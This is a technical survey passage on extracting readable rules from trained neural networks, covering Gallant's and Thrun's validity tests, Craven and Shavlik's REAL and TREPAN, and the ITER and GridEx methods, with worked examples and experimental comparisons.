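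Networks that choose the class with the largest total need a different comparison. *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy* (Gallant, 1987) gives a small example in which the outputs G2 and G3 have totals of -3 and 4 so far, and two inputs are still unknown. The unknown inputs affect both totals in nearly the same way. One has a weight of 2 for G2 and 3 for G3, and the other has weights of -5 and -4. The gap of 7 between the totals can therefore change by only 1 + 1 = 2, so G2 cannot win. Separate ranges for the two totals would not show this, because each total can change by up to 7, enough for G2 to reach 4 or G3 to fall to -3.

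For networks with hidden layers, Craven describes a version of Gallant's test that passes intervals forward. The test fixes the inputs in the rule and lets the others take any value. It then calculates the lowest and highest output of each hidden unit and uses these ranges to calculate the range of each unit in the next layer. If even the lowest possible final output predicts the rule's class, the rule is valid. Unlike Saito and Nakano's two queries, this test never accepts an invalid rule.

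It does reject some valid ones, such as "if x2, then y" in the following network, which has logistic units and inputs coded as 0 and 1:

- h1 has a total of 8·x1 + 8·x2 - 12;
- h2 has a total of -8·x1 + 8·x2 - 4;
- y has a total of 8·h1 + 8·h2 - 4, and the network predicts y if this is above 0.

To test "if x2, then y", Gallant's method sets x2 to 1 and lets x1 range from 0 to 1. The totals of h1 and h2 can then each be anywhere from -4 to 4, so their outputs range from 0.018 to 0.982. The test allows for both outputs being at their lowest, which would make the total for y 8 × 0.018 + 8 × 0.018 - 4, or about -3.7, so it rejects the rule. But h1 and h2 can't both be low, because when x2 is 1, raising x1 increases h1 by exactly as much as it decreases h2. The two outputs therefore always add up to 1, and the total for y is always 4.

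### Proving a rule by contradiction

Thrun's test starts by assuming that the rule is wrong. It adds the opposite conclusion to the rule's conditions and looks for a contradiction. In the example, it assumes that x2 is 1 and that the total for y is at most 0:

1. If the total for y is at most 0, then h1 and h2 add up to at most 0.5.
2. h2 is at least 0.018, so h1 is at most 0.482. By the same reasoning, h2 is at most 0.482.
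3. For h1 to be at most 0.482, its total, 8·x1 - 4, must be at most -0.07, so x1 is at most 0.491.
4. For h2 to be at most 0.482, its total, -8·x1 + 4, must be at most -0.07, so x1 is at least 0.509.

No value of x1 satisfies both limits. The assumption is therefore impossible, and the rule is valid.

The test gives each unit a validity interval, the range of outputs still considered possible. The logistic function is not linear, but it always increases, so the test can convert a range of outputs exactly into a range of total inputs. The conditions between two neighbouring layers are then all linear, so the test can use linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear conditions. The forward phase narrows the intervals in the later layer, and the backward phase narrows those in the earlier one. The test repeats both phases through all the layers.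 The intervals never widen, and an empty one is a contradiction.

Some proofs need several rounds. If y's bias is -6 instead of -4, y's total is always 2, so the rule is still valid. The first round only narrows x1 to between about 0.37 and 0.63. This raises the lowest possible output of h1 and h2 to about 0.27, and the contradiction appears in the second round. Maire (2000) showed in *On the convergence of validity interval analysis* that the narrowing always finishes in one run for networks with a single layer of weights and converges at an exponential average rate for networks with more layers.

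Linear programming also allows more varied rules. For example, "at least 2 of x1, x2 and x3" becomes the condition x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2. Craven points out that Thrun's test can also handle conclusions such as "this output is larger than all the others".

If the test finds no contradiction, the rule may be invalid, or it may be valid but not provable by this test. The test cannot distinguish these cases, so a search has to treat both as failures.

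### Two ways to propose rules

For features with discrete values, Thrun uses a breadth-first search from general to specific. The search keeps a list of unproven rules, starting with the most general ones, such as "everything is in class C" and "nothing is in class C". When the test proves a rule, the search removes it from the list. Otherwise it replaces the rule with more specific ones that together cover the same inputs. With true-or-false features, the search must end, because a rule that fixes every input leaves each unit only one possible output, and the test always gives the right answer for such a rule.

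Continuous features have no such lowest level, because the search can split an interval at any point and then split the parts again. Halving the ranges of five features once gives 32 boxes, and halving them three times gives 32,768. If the boundary between two classes runs through a box, the rule for that box is invalid and the search has to split it again. The splitting never ends unless the boundary follows the sides of the boxes.

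For continuous features, Thrun therefore starts from an example. The example's exact values form a rule that covers a single point, which the test confirms immediately. The search then widens the intervals slightly and keeps each change only if the test can prove the wider rule. This avoids having to choose cut-offs in advance. As when removing literals, stopping early still leaves a valid rule, but the order of the changes affects the result. Suppose a network predicts "yes" when x1 + x2 is at most 1, both features range from 0 to 1, and the starting example has a value of 0.2 for both. Widening x1 as far as possible first gives "x1 ≤ 0.8 and x2 ≤ 0.2", which covers 16% of the inputs. Widening both evenly gives "x1 ≤ 0.5 and x2 ≤ 0.5", which covers 25%.

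Saito and Nakano's RN method, which Baron describes, also grows a region around a training example. It finds the range for each feature separately, keeping the other features at the example's values, and then combines the ranges. In the same example, it would find that x1 and x2 can each rise to 0.8. The resulting box would include the point where both are 0.8, where the network predicts "no". The RN method corrects such boxes by cutting out regions around negative examples that fall inside them, but it can only correct errors where it has negative examples. Thrun's test would reject this box without a negative example.

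Craven notes that Thrun described no search for problems that mix discrete and continuous features.

### Ten thousand rules for a robot arm

Thrun tested the bottom-up search on a network that models a five-joint Mitsubishi robot arm. The network uses the joint angles to calculate the position of the arm's tip and its angle to the table. Some combinations of joint angles would push the tip into the table and damage the arm, so Thrun wanted rules that separate safe combinations from unsafe ones. The network has five hidden units and four outputs, and he trained it on 8,192 examples. The hidden units take intermediate values and represent information jointly, which makes it difficult to extract rules one unit at a time.

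The search picked random combinations of angles. If no existing rule covered a combination, it became the seed for a new one. In one case, the seed had joint angles of 30°, 80°, 20°, 60° and -20°, which gave ten limits, a lower and an upper one for each joint. The search removed eight of them and left the rule

if joint 2 is at most 90.5° and joint 3 is at most 27.3°, then safe.

This rule covers 17.1% of all possible combinations, and Thrun reports that the search often found rules this general. Most of the later rules covered far less:

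| Rules extracted | Average coverage per rule | Combined coverage |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% |
| First 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% |
| First 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% |
| First 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% |

(Thrun also writes that 11 rules cover more than half of the input space on average, which does not fit these figures.)

The last 9,000 rules added less than 23 percentage points. The rules also overlap heavily, because the search only checks that a new seed is uncovered and does not stop its rule from growing into areas that other rules already cover. The volumes of the 10,000 rules add up to about 40 times the volume of the space they cover.

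Thrun found that seeds far from the boundary between safe and unsafe led to general rules, while seeds close to it led to specific ones. Because the boundary is curved, no finite number of boxes can cover everything. An operator who needs only some movements that the network classifies as safe could use the first few rules, but 10,000 rules are too many to read and still do not cover 15.6% of the combinations. The guarantee also applies only to the network, so if the network is wrong about the arm's position, a movement that follows a valid rule can still drive the arm into the table.

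Thrun also tried the method on the MONK's problems, using the originally published network weights, and reports that it recovered compact versions of the correct rules.

Testing each proposed change to a rule requires solving many small linear programs. In a network with five inputs, five hidden units and four outputs, one full round takes up to 38, two for each unit in each pair of neighbouring layers. Trying to remove all ten of a seed's limits would take up to 380, even if each attempt needed only one round and the search never tried a partial widening. Thrun acknowledges that the search can be very slow without knowledge of the problem to guide it, although he found the intervals converged reasonably fast in his experiments.

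### Valid rules that the test cannot prove

The backward phase corrects some of the errors of forward intervals, but not all of them. Thrun's test analyses one layer of weights at a time and passes only a separate interval for each hidden unit to the next. If two hidden units can each be off, but never at the same time, these intervals don't record that fact. Craven describes this as assuming that the hidden units act independently. In the network with two hidden units, the backward phase was able to recover the missing information from the inputs. With three hidden units, it can fail:

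- h1 has a total of -8·x1 + 8·x2 + 16·x3 - 12;
- h2 has a total of 8·x1 - 8·x2 + 16·x3 - 12;
- h3 has a total of 8·x1 + 8·x2 + 16·x3 - 20;
- y has a total of 8·h1 + 8·h2 + 8·h3 - 10.

When x3 is false, all three hidden units are nearly off and the network does not predict y. When x3 is true, at most one of them is off:

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | h3 | Total for y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 5.9 |
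| true | false | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 6.0 |
| false | true | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 6.0 |
| true | true | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 13.7 |

The rule "if x3, then y" therefore describes the network completely. It also holds if x1 and x2 take values between 0 and 1.

Thrun's test can't prove it. With x3 true and the other inputs free, each hidden unit can output anything from about 0.02 to 1. The assumption that the total for y is at most 0 limits the sum of the three outputs to 1.25. Any one of them could still be 1 if the other two were 0.02, so none of the intervals shrinks and the test ends without a contradiction. The inputs never turn two hidden units off together, but a separate interval for each unit can't represent that constraint.

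A top-down search then has to go deeper than necessary. A complete search for rules that predict y would return the following, with subsumed rules removed:

| Test | Rules for y |
|---|---|
| Exact | x3 |
| Thrun's | x1 and x3; not x1 and x3; x2 and x3; not x2 and x3 |
| Gallant's | x1 and x3; x2 and x3; not x1 and not x2 and x3 |

Every rule in the table is valid, and each of the three sets covers all the inputs on which the network predicts y. But the weaker tests lead to rules that are harder to read and take longer to find. In a problem with 20 true-or-false features, a search that fails to prove a valid one-literal rule has 38 two-literal versions of it to consider, and potentially another 684 with three literals. A limit on rule length, which Gallant used to keep his search manageable, can also reduce coverage. If rules could have only one literal, a search using either weaker test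 would find no rules for this network, even though a one-literal rule describes it exactly.

A bottom-up search, by contrast, stops too early. Suppose the seed has x1 and x2 false and x3 true. With Gallant's test, the search can't remove x1 or x2, so it keeps all three conditions. With Thrun's test, it can remove one of x1 and x2, but not both. If x1 is continuous and the search has already removed x2, it can raise the upper limit on x1 from 0 to about 0.65 before the test fails, although the rule remains valid up to 1.

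Widening the interval doesn't help, because a wider interval is a weaker constraint and makes the rule harder to prove. The search can only start from another seed and add another rule for the part it missed. In the robot-arm experiment, some of the 10,000 rules may exist for this reason rather than because of the curved boundary, but Thrun's figures do not separate the two causes.

Thrun describes the layer-by-layer analysis as overly careful. He suggests that a non-linear method could analyze several layers together and prove more rules, but warns that an efficient one might accept rules that are wrong about the network. He also writes that "Neural networks are their own best description", and doubts that compact and accurate rules exist for every network.

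Forward intervals are still in use. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, call them a popular way to verify deep networks and to train networks that are easier to verify. The loss of information about how quantities vary together is now called the "dependency effect". De Weerdt, Chu and Mulder (2009), in *Neural Network Output Optimization Using Interval Analysis*, list this effect and heavy computation among the technique's main drawbacks. Special training can reduce the effect but not always remove it. A network is robust if small changes to its inputs leave its answers correct. Mirman et al. (2022), in *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness*, proved that for some simple datasets, interval analysis cannot certify any network as robust, even though robust networks exist. Exact verifiers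 avoid the problem by tracking how the hidden units vary together, which can take far more computation.

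## Rules generalised from examples: Craven and Shavlik's method

A bottom-up extractor can build a rule set from individual examples, including for networks with true-or-false inputs. In *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1994) proposed treating extraction as a learning problem instead of a search problem. A search tests candidate rules against the network one by one, while a learner finds a description that fits examples of a concept, which here is whatever the network computes.

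Because an extractor can query the network on any input, it can get as many labelled examples as it needs from any part of the input space. Craven calls a request for the class of a single input a membership query. The bottom-up algorithm also needs a validity query, which checks whether a rule is valid. For a single unit, this can be checked with the worst-case total. For a network with hidden layers, an interval test such as Gallant's or Thrun's can confirm that a rule is valid, but some valid rules fail the test.

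### From an example to a rule

The algorithm for conjunctive rules, which Duch's tutorial lists as REAL ("Rule Extraction As Learning"), repeats five steps:

1. Draw an example and let the network classify it.
2. If an existing rule for that class covers the example, skip it and draw another.
3. Otherwise, turn the example into a fully specific rule, with one literal for each feature.
4. Try removing each literal in turn. Leave it out if the validity query succeeds without it, and put it back if not.
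5. Add the finished rule to the list.

One pass through the literals is enough. A literal that is necessary at one point stays necessary as the rule becomes more general, because the rule still covers every input it covered before. A rule over n features therefore takes n validity queries, and if every answer is correct, the result is maximally general.

Suppose the first example for the unit with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and -4 and a bias of -9 has x1 to x4 true and x5 false. Trying the literals in order gives the following:

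| Literal tried | Lowest total without it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | -1 | keep |
| x2 | 1 | remove |
| x3 | -3 | keep |
| x4 | 1 | remove |
| not x5 | -3 | keep |

After five tests, the rule is "if x1 and x3 and not x5, then active". Two more seeds complete the list:

| Seed (x1, x2, x3, x4, x5) | Literals removed | Rule for "active" |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | x2, x4 | x1 and x3 and not x5 |
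| 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | not x3, not x4 | x1 and x2 and not x5 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 1 | not x4, x5 | x1 and x2 and x3 |

The three rules take 15 tests, compared with seven for a top-down search that tries the heaviest weights first. The algorithm also has to find the seeds. If it draws inputs at random, it needs on average four draws to find an active input, eight more to find one that the first rule doesn't cover, and another 16 to find one that neither of the first two covers, for a total of 28. Each draw takes little computation because it requires only one classification and a check against the existing rules.

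The validity query makes the rules reliable. RULENEG, which Pop, Hayward and Diederich developed in the same year, also starts from an example and takes one step per feature. But as Duch describes it, RULENEG changes each feature of the example separately, with the others left as they were, and keeps the features whose change alters the network's answer. With the first seed above, changing any one of x2, x3, x4 or x5 leaves the unit active, so RULENEG keeps only x1 and returns "if x1, then active". This rule is wrong for half of the 16 inputs it covers, because the unit stays active if one of the conditions x2, x3 and "not x5" fails, but not if two fail. Craven and Shavlik's kind of algorithm avoids the error because it tests each removal on the rule left by the earlier removals, and over all the inputs that the rule would then cover.

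### Why larger problems favour seeds

In the bottom-up algorithm, the number of tests per rule depends on the number of features, not on the length of the rule, whereas the work in a top-down search grows rapidly with rule length. Suppose a network has 40 true-or-false inputs and predicts a certain class only when ten particular conditions hold. A breadth-first search for rules that relate the inputs directly to the output would have to reject about 162 billion shorter candidates before reaching rules of the right length. The bottom-up algorithm needs 40 tests once it has a seed. Finding a seed by drawing random inputs would take about 1,024 draws on average, because one input in 1,024 meets the ten conditions.

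Drawing inputs at random is impractical if the rule is much longer. With 30 conditions, only about one input in a billion would be a suitable seed. The network's training examples are then a better source of seeds, since they probably include some members of the class.

Seeds don't help when the complete list of rules is long. The unit that needs any 11 of its 21 inputs has 352,716 maximally general rules. The bottom-up algorithm makes 21 tests for each rule, or 7.4 million in total, about five times as many as a breadth-first search makes. It would also have to draw more than 20 million random inputs, because each input with exactly 11 features on is covered by only one rule, and nearly all of these inputs have to turn up as seeds.

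Craven and Shavlik also describe an algorithm for M-of-N rules, which can replace such a list. One way to get an M-of-N rule from a seed is to keep generalising once no more literals can be removed. For the 21-input unit, removing literals leaves a conjunctive rule with 11 of them, which is the same as "at least 11 of these 11". Adding a twelfth input without raising the required number makes the rule more general, since any 11 of the 12 will now do. The rule stays valid after this addition and the next nine. After 21 tests to remove literals and ten to add them, a single rule describes the whole unit.

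This stops working on the example unit. Adding x2 to "x1 and x3 and not x5" gives "at least 3 of {x1, x2, x3, not x5}", which is invalid because without x1 the other three conditions bring the total only to -1. The unit needs the mixed form "x1 and at least 2 of {x2, x3, not x5}", which simple additions to one list can't produce.

In their experiments, Craven and Shavlik found their method more efficient than conventional search-based approaches. Two years later, however, they cited this work among the evidence that purely conjunctive rule sets are typically far too complex to understand.

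### What the seeds and the order determine

A complete top-down search always returns the same rules for the same network, whereas a bottom-up extractor may return different rules on different runs. The lists can differ in length as well as content.

Suppose a network predicts y if x1 and x2 are both true, or if x1 is false and x3 is true. It has three maximally general rules for y:

- if x1 and x2, then y;
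- if not x1 and x3, then y;
- if x2 and x3, then y.

The first two rules cover every input for which the network predicts y, so the third is unnecessary. If the extractor tries to remove x1 first and the first seed has all three features true, it will find the third rule. It then still needs the other two, so the list has three rules. If it tries the features in the opposite order, the same seed leads to "x1 and x2". Every later seed leads to "not x1 and x3", so the list is complete with two rules.

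The shorter list is easier to read, but it omits the fact that x2 and x3 together guarantee y whatever x1 is. A doctor who can't measure x1 would want to know this. An extractor could help that doctor by always trying to remove x1 first, since the order of removal determines which features the rules avoid when there is a choice. It could also delete any rule from the finished list whose inputs the others already cover, though this requires another round of testing.

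Rules grown from different seeds can overlap even when all of them are needed. In the example unit, two of the eight active inputs fall under all three rules. Valid rules never contradict each other, so the overlap causes no wrong answers, but adding up the rules' coverage overstates how much of the network they describe. Thrun's 10,000 rules for the robot arm had the same problem on a much larger scale.

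The more serious loss is coverage, because the list of rules can be incomplete even when every rule on it is valid. The rule "if x1 and x2 and x3, then active" is the only one that applies when x5 is true, but with the order of removal used above, only two of the 32 inputs can lead to it. After 20 random draws, there is still about a 28% chance that the extractor has not found it.

The draws indicate roughly how much the rules miss. If the rules cover 300 random inputs from a class in a row, they very probably miss less than 1% of that class. This estimate only holds for inputs drawn in the same way. An extractor that takes its seeds from hospital records may cover nearly all the patients in those records and still have no rule for a kind of patient the hospital has never treated.

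Craven prefers to draw inputs that resemble those that occur in practice and to accept more errors elsewhere, because many networks may have no short description that is faithful everywhere. Drawing inputs uniformly makes sense if the extracted description should be equally faithful for all inputs. Unlabelled data can help, because the network supplies the labels. Molecular biology, for example, has many DNA sequences of unknown function, which are of little use for ordinary training but can be used as queries.

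### TREPAN: queries in a top-down method

In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), Craven and Shavlik still learned from queries but worked top down instead of bottom up. Their algorithm, TREPAN, grows a decision tree using only membership queries, so it needs no worst-case calculation and no access to the weights. It works with any neural network or other classifier.

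TREPAN first replaces the training examples' original labels with the network's predictions. It then splits the examples as C4.5 does, but with three important changes.

In an ordinary decision tree, each split leaves fewer examples for the next one, so the lower splits are chosen using few examples. TREPAN generates new inputs that meet all the conditions on the path to the current node and has the network classify them. In the reported experiments, it used at least 1,000 inputs to choose each split. To generate an input, it draws a value for each feature according to how often such values occur in the training data.

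Drawing each feature separately can produce unrealistic combinations, such as an adult's height with an infant's weight. In the thesis version of TREPAN, Craven reduces this problem by re-estimating the frequencies at lower nodes, using only the training examples that reach them. If an earlier split has separated adults from infants, the new estimates reflect this. But they are based on fewer examples, so TREPAN adopts them only if they differ significantly from the previous ones.

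Secondly, TREPAN doesn't finish one branch before starting another. It always expands the node N with the highest value of

f(N) = reach(N) × (1 - fidelity(N)),

where reach(N) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity(N) is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. A node that 40% of inputs reach, with a fidelity of 95%, scores 0.02. One that only 10% reach, with a fidelity of 70%, scores 0.03, so TREPAN expands it first. A user can stop the process at any size and will have a tree whose splits went where they seemed likely to help most.

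The third change is that a split can be an M-of-N test. TREPAN picks the best single condition and tries to improve it by adding conditions one at a time, either keeping the required number the same or raising it by one. It compares tests by their gain ratio, which is the reduction in uncertainty about the class divided by the amount of information in the split itself. On the example unit, if all 32 inputs are equally common, the first split develops as follows:

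| Test | Gain ratio |
|---|---|
| x1 | 0.31 |
| at least 2 of {x1, x2} | 0.37 |
| at least 3 of {x1, x2, x3} | 0.54 |
| at least 3 of {x1, x2, x3, not x5} | 0.65 |

No further addition improves the result. Every input that fails this test leaves the unit inactive. For inputs that pass, the unit is active exactly when x1 is true, so a split on x1 finishes the tree. These two tests describe the unit completely, whereas C4.5's tree needed three separate rules for the active inputs.

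TREPAN scales to large problems because it does not search for all the rules. The promoter task allows about 2 × 10^34 sequences, but a tree with 15 splits at 1,000 inputs per split needs only about 15,000 classified inputs, plus those used to decide when to stop. The number of queries depends mainly on the size of the tree, which the user limits.

TREPAN doesn't guarantee valid rules, because a path through its tree describes only what the network usually does. With the settings used in the experiments, a node becomes a leaf once there is at least 95% confidence that no more than 5% of the inputs reaching it belong to other classes. Other nodes remain leaves only because the tree has reached its maximum size, and the inputs reaching them can be far more mixed. Like other tree learners, TREPAN also has difficulty with XOR problems, and querying more inputs can't fix this.

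### How closely the trees follow the networks

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks with two classes each: diagnosing heart disease, predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes, recognising protein-coding regions in DNA, and recognising promoters. The networks had at most 40 hidden units in one layer, and the trees had at most 15 splits. All the figures are for test examples:

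| Task | Accuracy, network | Accuracy, C4.5 | Accuracy, TREPAN | Fidelity, TREPAN | Network's mistakes repeated by TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | about 90% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | about 83% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | about 58% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | about 40% |

The last column follows from the others. With only two classes, exactly one of the tree and the network is right whenever they disagree. On promoters, they disagree on 14.3% of the examples, and the tree is three percentage points less accurate. The tree must therefore be right and the network wrong on about 5.65% of the examples, and the reverse on about 8.65%. The network is wrong on 9.4% of the examples overall, so the tree repeats only about two in five of the network's mistakes.

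TREPAN's trees thus follow the networks' mistakes closely on two of the tasks and rather poorly on promoters. The 40% on promoters is still better than the 10% for MofN's rules, but the comparison is only rough because Towell and Shavlik measured the 10% on training examples from a smaller version of the dataset.

The results favour TREPAN more clearly for someone who mainly wants an accurate tree. Its trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, and the difference was statistically significant on all but promoters. Craven and Shavlik also tested ID2-of-3, a program by Murphy and Pazzani that learns trees with M-of-N tests directly from the data. It was less accurate than TREPAN on every task, and less accurate than C4.5 on two. The M-of-N tests alone therefore don't explain TREPAN's advantage, which must come largely from learning from the network. On protein coding, however,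 TREPAN was only half a point ahead of ID2-of-3.

The trees were also small:

| Task | Splits, C4.5 | Splits, TREPAN | Conditions, C4.5 | Conditions, ID2-of-3 | Conditions, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 17.5 | 11.8 | 17.5 | 48.8 | 20.8 |
| Voting | 20.1 | 11.2 | 20.1 | 77.3 | 20.8 |
| Protein coding | 155.0 | 10.0 | 155.0 | 455.3 | 36.0 |
| Promoters | 11.2 | 9.2 | 11.2 | 47.5 | 23.8 |

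An M-of-N test with four listed conditions counts here as four. Craven and Shavlik conclude that TREPAN's trees are as comprehensible as those of ordinary tree learners. This is partly because TREPAN was limited to 15 splits, while C4.5 had no comparable limit and grew a tree with 155 splits on protein coding. Counting conditions may also make TREPAN's trees look slightly easier to follow than they are, since an M-of-N test requires readers to check several conditions and keep count, whereas each step in a C4.5 tree has only one condition to check.

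Later results show how much the size of the trees can vary. Craven and Shavlik, in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining* (1997), report figures for five tasks, including diagnosing faults in telephone circuits and predicting exchange rates:

| Task | Accuracy, network | Accuracy, TREPAN | Accuracy, C4.5 | Conditions, TREPAN | Conditions, C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 93.1% | 90.4% | 70.5 | 153.3 |
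| Heart disease | 84.5% | 83.2% | 74.6% | 24.4 | 15.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.4% | 85.0% | 105.5 | 7.0 |
| Telephone faults | 65.3% | 63.3% | 60.7% | 26.3 | 35.0 |
| Exchange rates | 61.6% | 60.6% | 54.6% | 14.0 | 53.0 |

TREPAN is again more accurate than C4.5 throughout, and on exchange rates its tree is also much smaller. Craven and Shavlik deliberately chose tasks on which networks predict better than C4.5. On promoters, TREPAN's tree has 15 times as many conditions as C4.5's, although Craven and Shavlik describe the two programs' trees as roughly comparable in size. The larger tree is 2.4 percentage points more accurate than C4.5's, but no more accurate than TREPAN's earlier trees for the same task, which had less than a quarter as many conditions.

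## ITER and GridEx: growing boxes against dividing the space

Most of the rules so far end in a class, such as "active" or "safe". Many networks predict a number instead, often from continuous features. ITER and GridEx are pedagogical methods for such networks. Each of their rules gives a range for every feature and a single predicted number, for example:

if x1 is between 0.2 and 0.5 and x2 is between 0 and 0.4, then predict 17.

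The ranges mark out a rectangle in the input space if there are two features, and a box if there are more. Researchers call this box a hypercube even if its sides differ in length. ITER grows its boxes from single points, while GridEx divides the whole space into boxes.

A network with a numerical output rarely predicts exactly the same number throughout a box, so these rules are rarely strictly valid. Both methods look for boxes in which the network's outputs are similar, and predict the average output in each box. Thrun widened an interval only if he could prove the wider rule, but ITER and GridEx rely on samples. If a network behaves differently in 1% of a box, 15 random samples miss that part 86% of the time. Fidelity is therefore a matter of degree, and is usually measured as the average difference between the rules' predictions and the network's.

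### ITER: one strip at a time

Huysmans, Baesens and Vanthienen (2006), in *ITER*, proposed the bottom-up method. It starts from one or more random points, which it treats as tiny boxes, and repeats these steps:

1. Form a thin strip on each side of every box, two for each feature.
2. Compare the network's average output in each strip with the average in the neighbouring box. If a strip contains too few training examples, generate random inputs and query the network.
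3. Add the most similar strip to its box. If even this strip differs by more than a set threshold, turn it into a new box.

Boxes cannot overlap. ITER stops when they fill the space, when none can grow, or when it reaches a set number of iterations.

Suppose x1 and x2 both range from 0 to 1, and a network predicts 10 if x1 is below 0.6 and 20 otherwise. ITER starts at the point where both features are 0.2, with strips 0.1 wide and a threshold of 2. The first 16 iterations extend the box until it covers everything with x1 below 0.6. The only strip left covers x1 from 0.6 to 0.7. Its average prediction differs from the box's by 10, which exceeds the threshold, so it becomes a new box, and three more iterations widen that box to the edge of the space. After 20 iterations, ITER has two rules that describe the network exactly.

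This result depends on the starting point. If ITER starts with x1 at 0.25, one strip runs from 0.55 to 0.65 and contains outputs of both 10 and 20. This strip becomes a separate box that predicts 15, which is wrong by 5 everywhere inside it. Thinner strips would shrink this box but require more iterations.

### GridEx: slicing the whole space

Sabbatini, Ciatto and Omicini (2021), in *GridEx*, kept ITER's form of rule and reversed the direction. GridEx starts with the smallest box that contains all the training examples and works downwards:

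1. Cut the box into equal slices along each feature.
2. Discard every resulting box that contains no training examples.
3. Query the network in each remaining box and calculate the standard deviation of its outputs, a measure of how much they vary.
4. Keep the boxes below a set threshold, and merge neighbouring ones if the merged box also stays below it.
5. Divide the other boxes again in the same way, up to a set number of levels.

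In the example, assume the training examples are spread evenly and GridEx halves each feature, again with a threshold of 2. The first level gives four quarters. The output is always 10 in the two quarters with x1 below 0.5, so GridEx merges them. In the other two, a fifth of the outputs are 10 and the rest are 20, so their standard deviation is 4.

GridEx therefore cuts each of these two quarters into four. The parts with x1 above 0.75 are now uniform. In the parts with x1 between 0.5 and 0.75, the standard deviation has risen to 4.9 because the mixture is more even than before. If GridEx stops here, it predicts 16 in these mixed parts.

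| Method | Rules | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| ITER, starting with x1 at 0.2 | 2 | 0 |
| ITER, starting with x1 at 0.25 | 3 | 0.5 |
| GridEx, halving once | 3 | 1.6 |
| GridEx, halving twice | 7 | 1.2 |
| GridEx, five slices of x1 only | 2 | 0 |

Halving twice produces seven rules for a network that needs two, and the rules are still wrong near the boundary. The last row uses adaptive splitting, Sabbatini and colleagues' term for giving more slices to features that matter more to the output. Five slices work here because one of the cuts falls at 0.6. With six slices, the nearest cuts would be at 0.5 and 0.67, leaving a mixed strip between them. Sabbatini and Calegari (2023), in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Workflows for Hypercube- and Clustering-based Knowledge Extractors*, describe the position of the cuts as critical. ITER's boxes can have sides of any length, so it adapts more easily to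 boundaries that don't line up with evenly spaced cuts.

### Six prediction tasks

Sabbatini and colleagues ran both methods on networks with one or two hidden layers, trained on six datasets with between 768 and 36,733 examples. They also included CART, a decision-tree program that can predict numbers. ITER's strips were a tenth of each feature's range, twice the original default, and it could use up to 600 iterations. The table counts ITER's boxes in two ways, because many of them contain no training examples:

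| Task | Features | ITER, all boxes | ITER, boxes with examples | GridEx | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Power plant | 4 | 329 | 16 | 18 | 15 |
| Airfoil noise | 5 | 113 | 64 | 38 | 50 |
| Energy efficiency | 8 | 55 | 25 | 13 | 40 |
| Gas turbine | 10 | 44 | 14 | 41 | 50 |
| Wine quality | 11 | 23 | 11 | 12 | 15 |

The average errors on the test examples were as follows:

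| Task | From network, ITER | From network, GridEx | From network, CART | From data, ITER | From data, GridEx | From data, CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Power plant | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.44 | 5.37 | 4.37 | 4.49 |
| Airfoil noise | 3.40 | 2.57 | 2.08 | 4.24 | 3.27 | 3.06 |
| Energy efficiency | 2.37 | 1.23 | 0.59 | 3.52 | 2.65 | 2.78 |
| Gas turbine | 7.88 | 5.51 | 3.53 | 8.77 | 6.79 | 4.88 |
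| Wine quality | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

GridEx matched both the network and the data more closely than ITER did on every task. On wine quality, ITER's rules matched the network less closely than always predicting the average would have. The comparison is not entirely even, because Sabbatini and colleagues chose the slices separately for each task and gave GridEx a lower threshold than ITER on five of the six. The two thresholds measure different things, but a lower threshold generally means more uniform boxes and smaller errors.

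They also write that GridEx produces no more rules than ITER or CART in almost all cases, even when ITER's empty boxes are left out. Their own figures do not support this. Without the empty boxes, ITER has fewer rules than GridEx on three of the six tasks, including the gas turbine, where ITER has 14 and GridEx has 41.

CART's trees follow the network more closely than GridEx's rules on the five harder tasks, though usually with more rules. On the power plant task, CART also needs fewer rules. A tree can place each cut where it helps most, whereas GridEx has to space its cuts equally.

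### Why growing is slower here

ITER used all 600 iterations on four of the six tasks and averaged 582 on a fifth, while GridEx never went beyond two levels of division. Sabbatini and colleagues conclude that GridEx needs less time, but they give no running times, and an ITER iteration and a GridEx level involve different amounts of work.

With true-or-false features, growing a rule from an example was often faster on larger problems, because a single test can remove a literal and double the number of inputs the rule covers. A continuous feature has no single condition to remove, so ITER has to find the edge of the box in small steps, widening only one side of one box per iteration. With strips a tenth of the range wide, growing one box from a point to the whole space takes 20 iterations for two features and 110 for eleven. Strips a hundredth of the range wide would take ten times as many.

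Choosing a strip adds to the work. With eleven features and 20 boxes, ITER compares up to 440 strips in each iteration. It adds one and discards the rest, although it will form most of them again in the next iteration. This waste comes from ITER's design, and other bottom-up methods could avoid it, for example by storing the earlier comparisons.

ITER's task is also harder than that of Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, because its boxes must fill the space without overlapping. ITER doesn't favour regions that contain data. On the power plant data, 313 of its 329 boxes contained no training examples.

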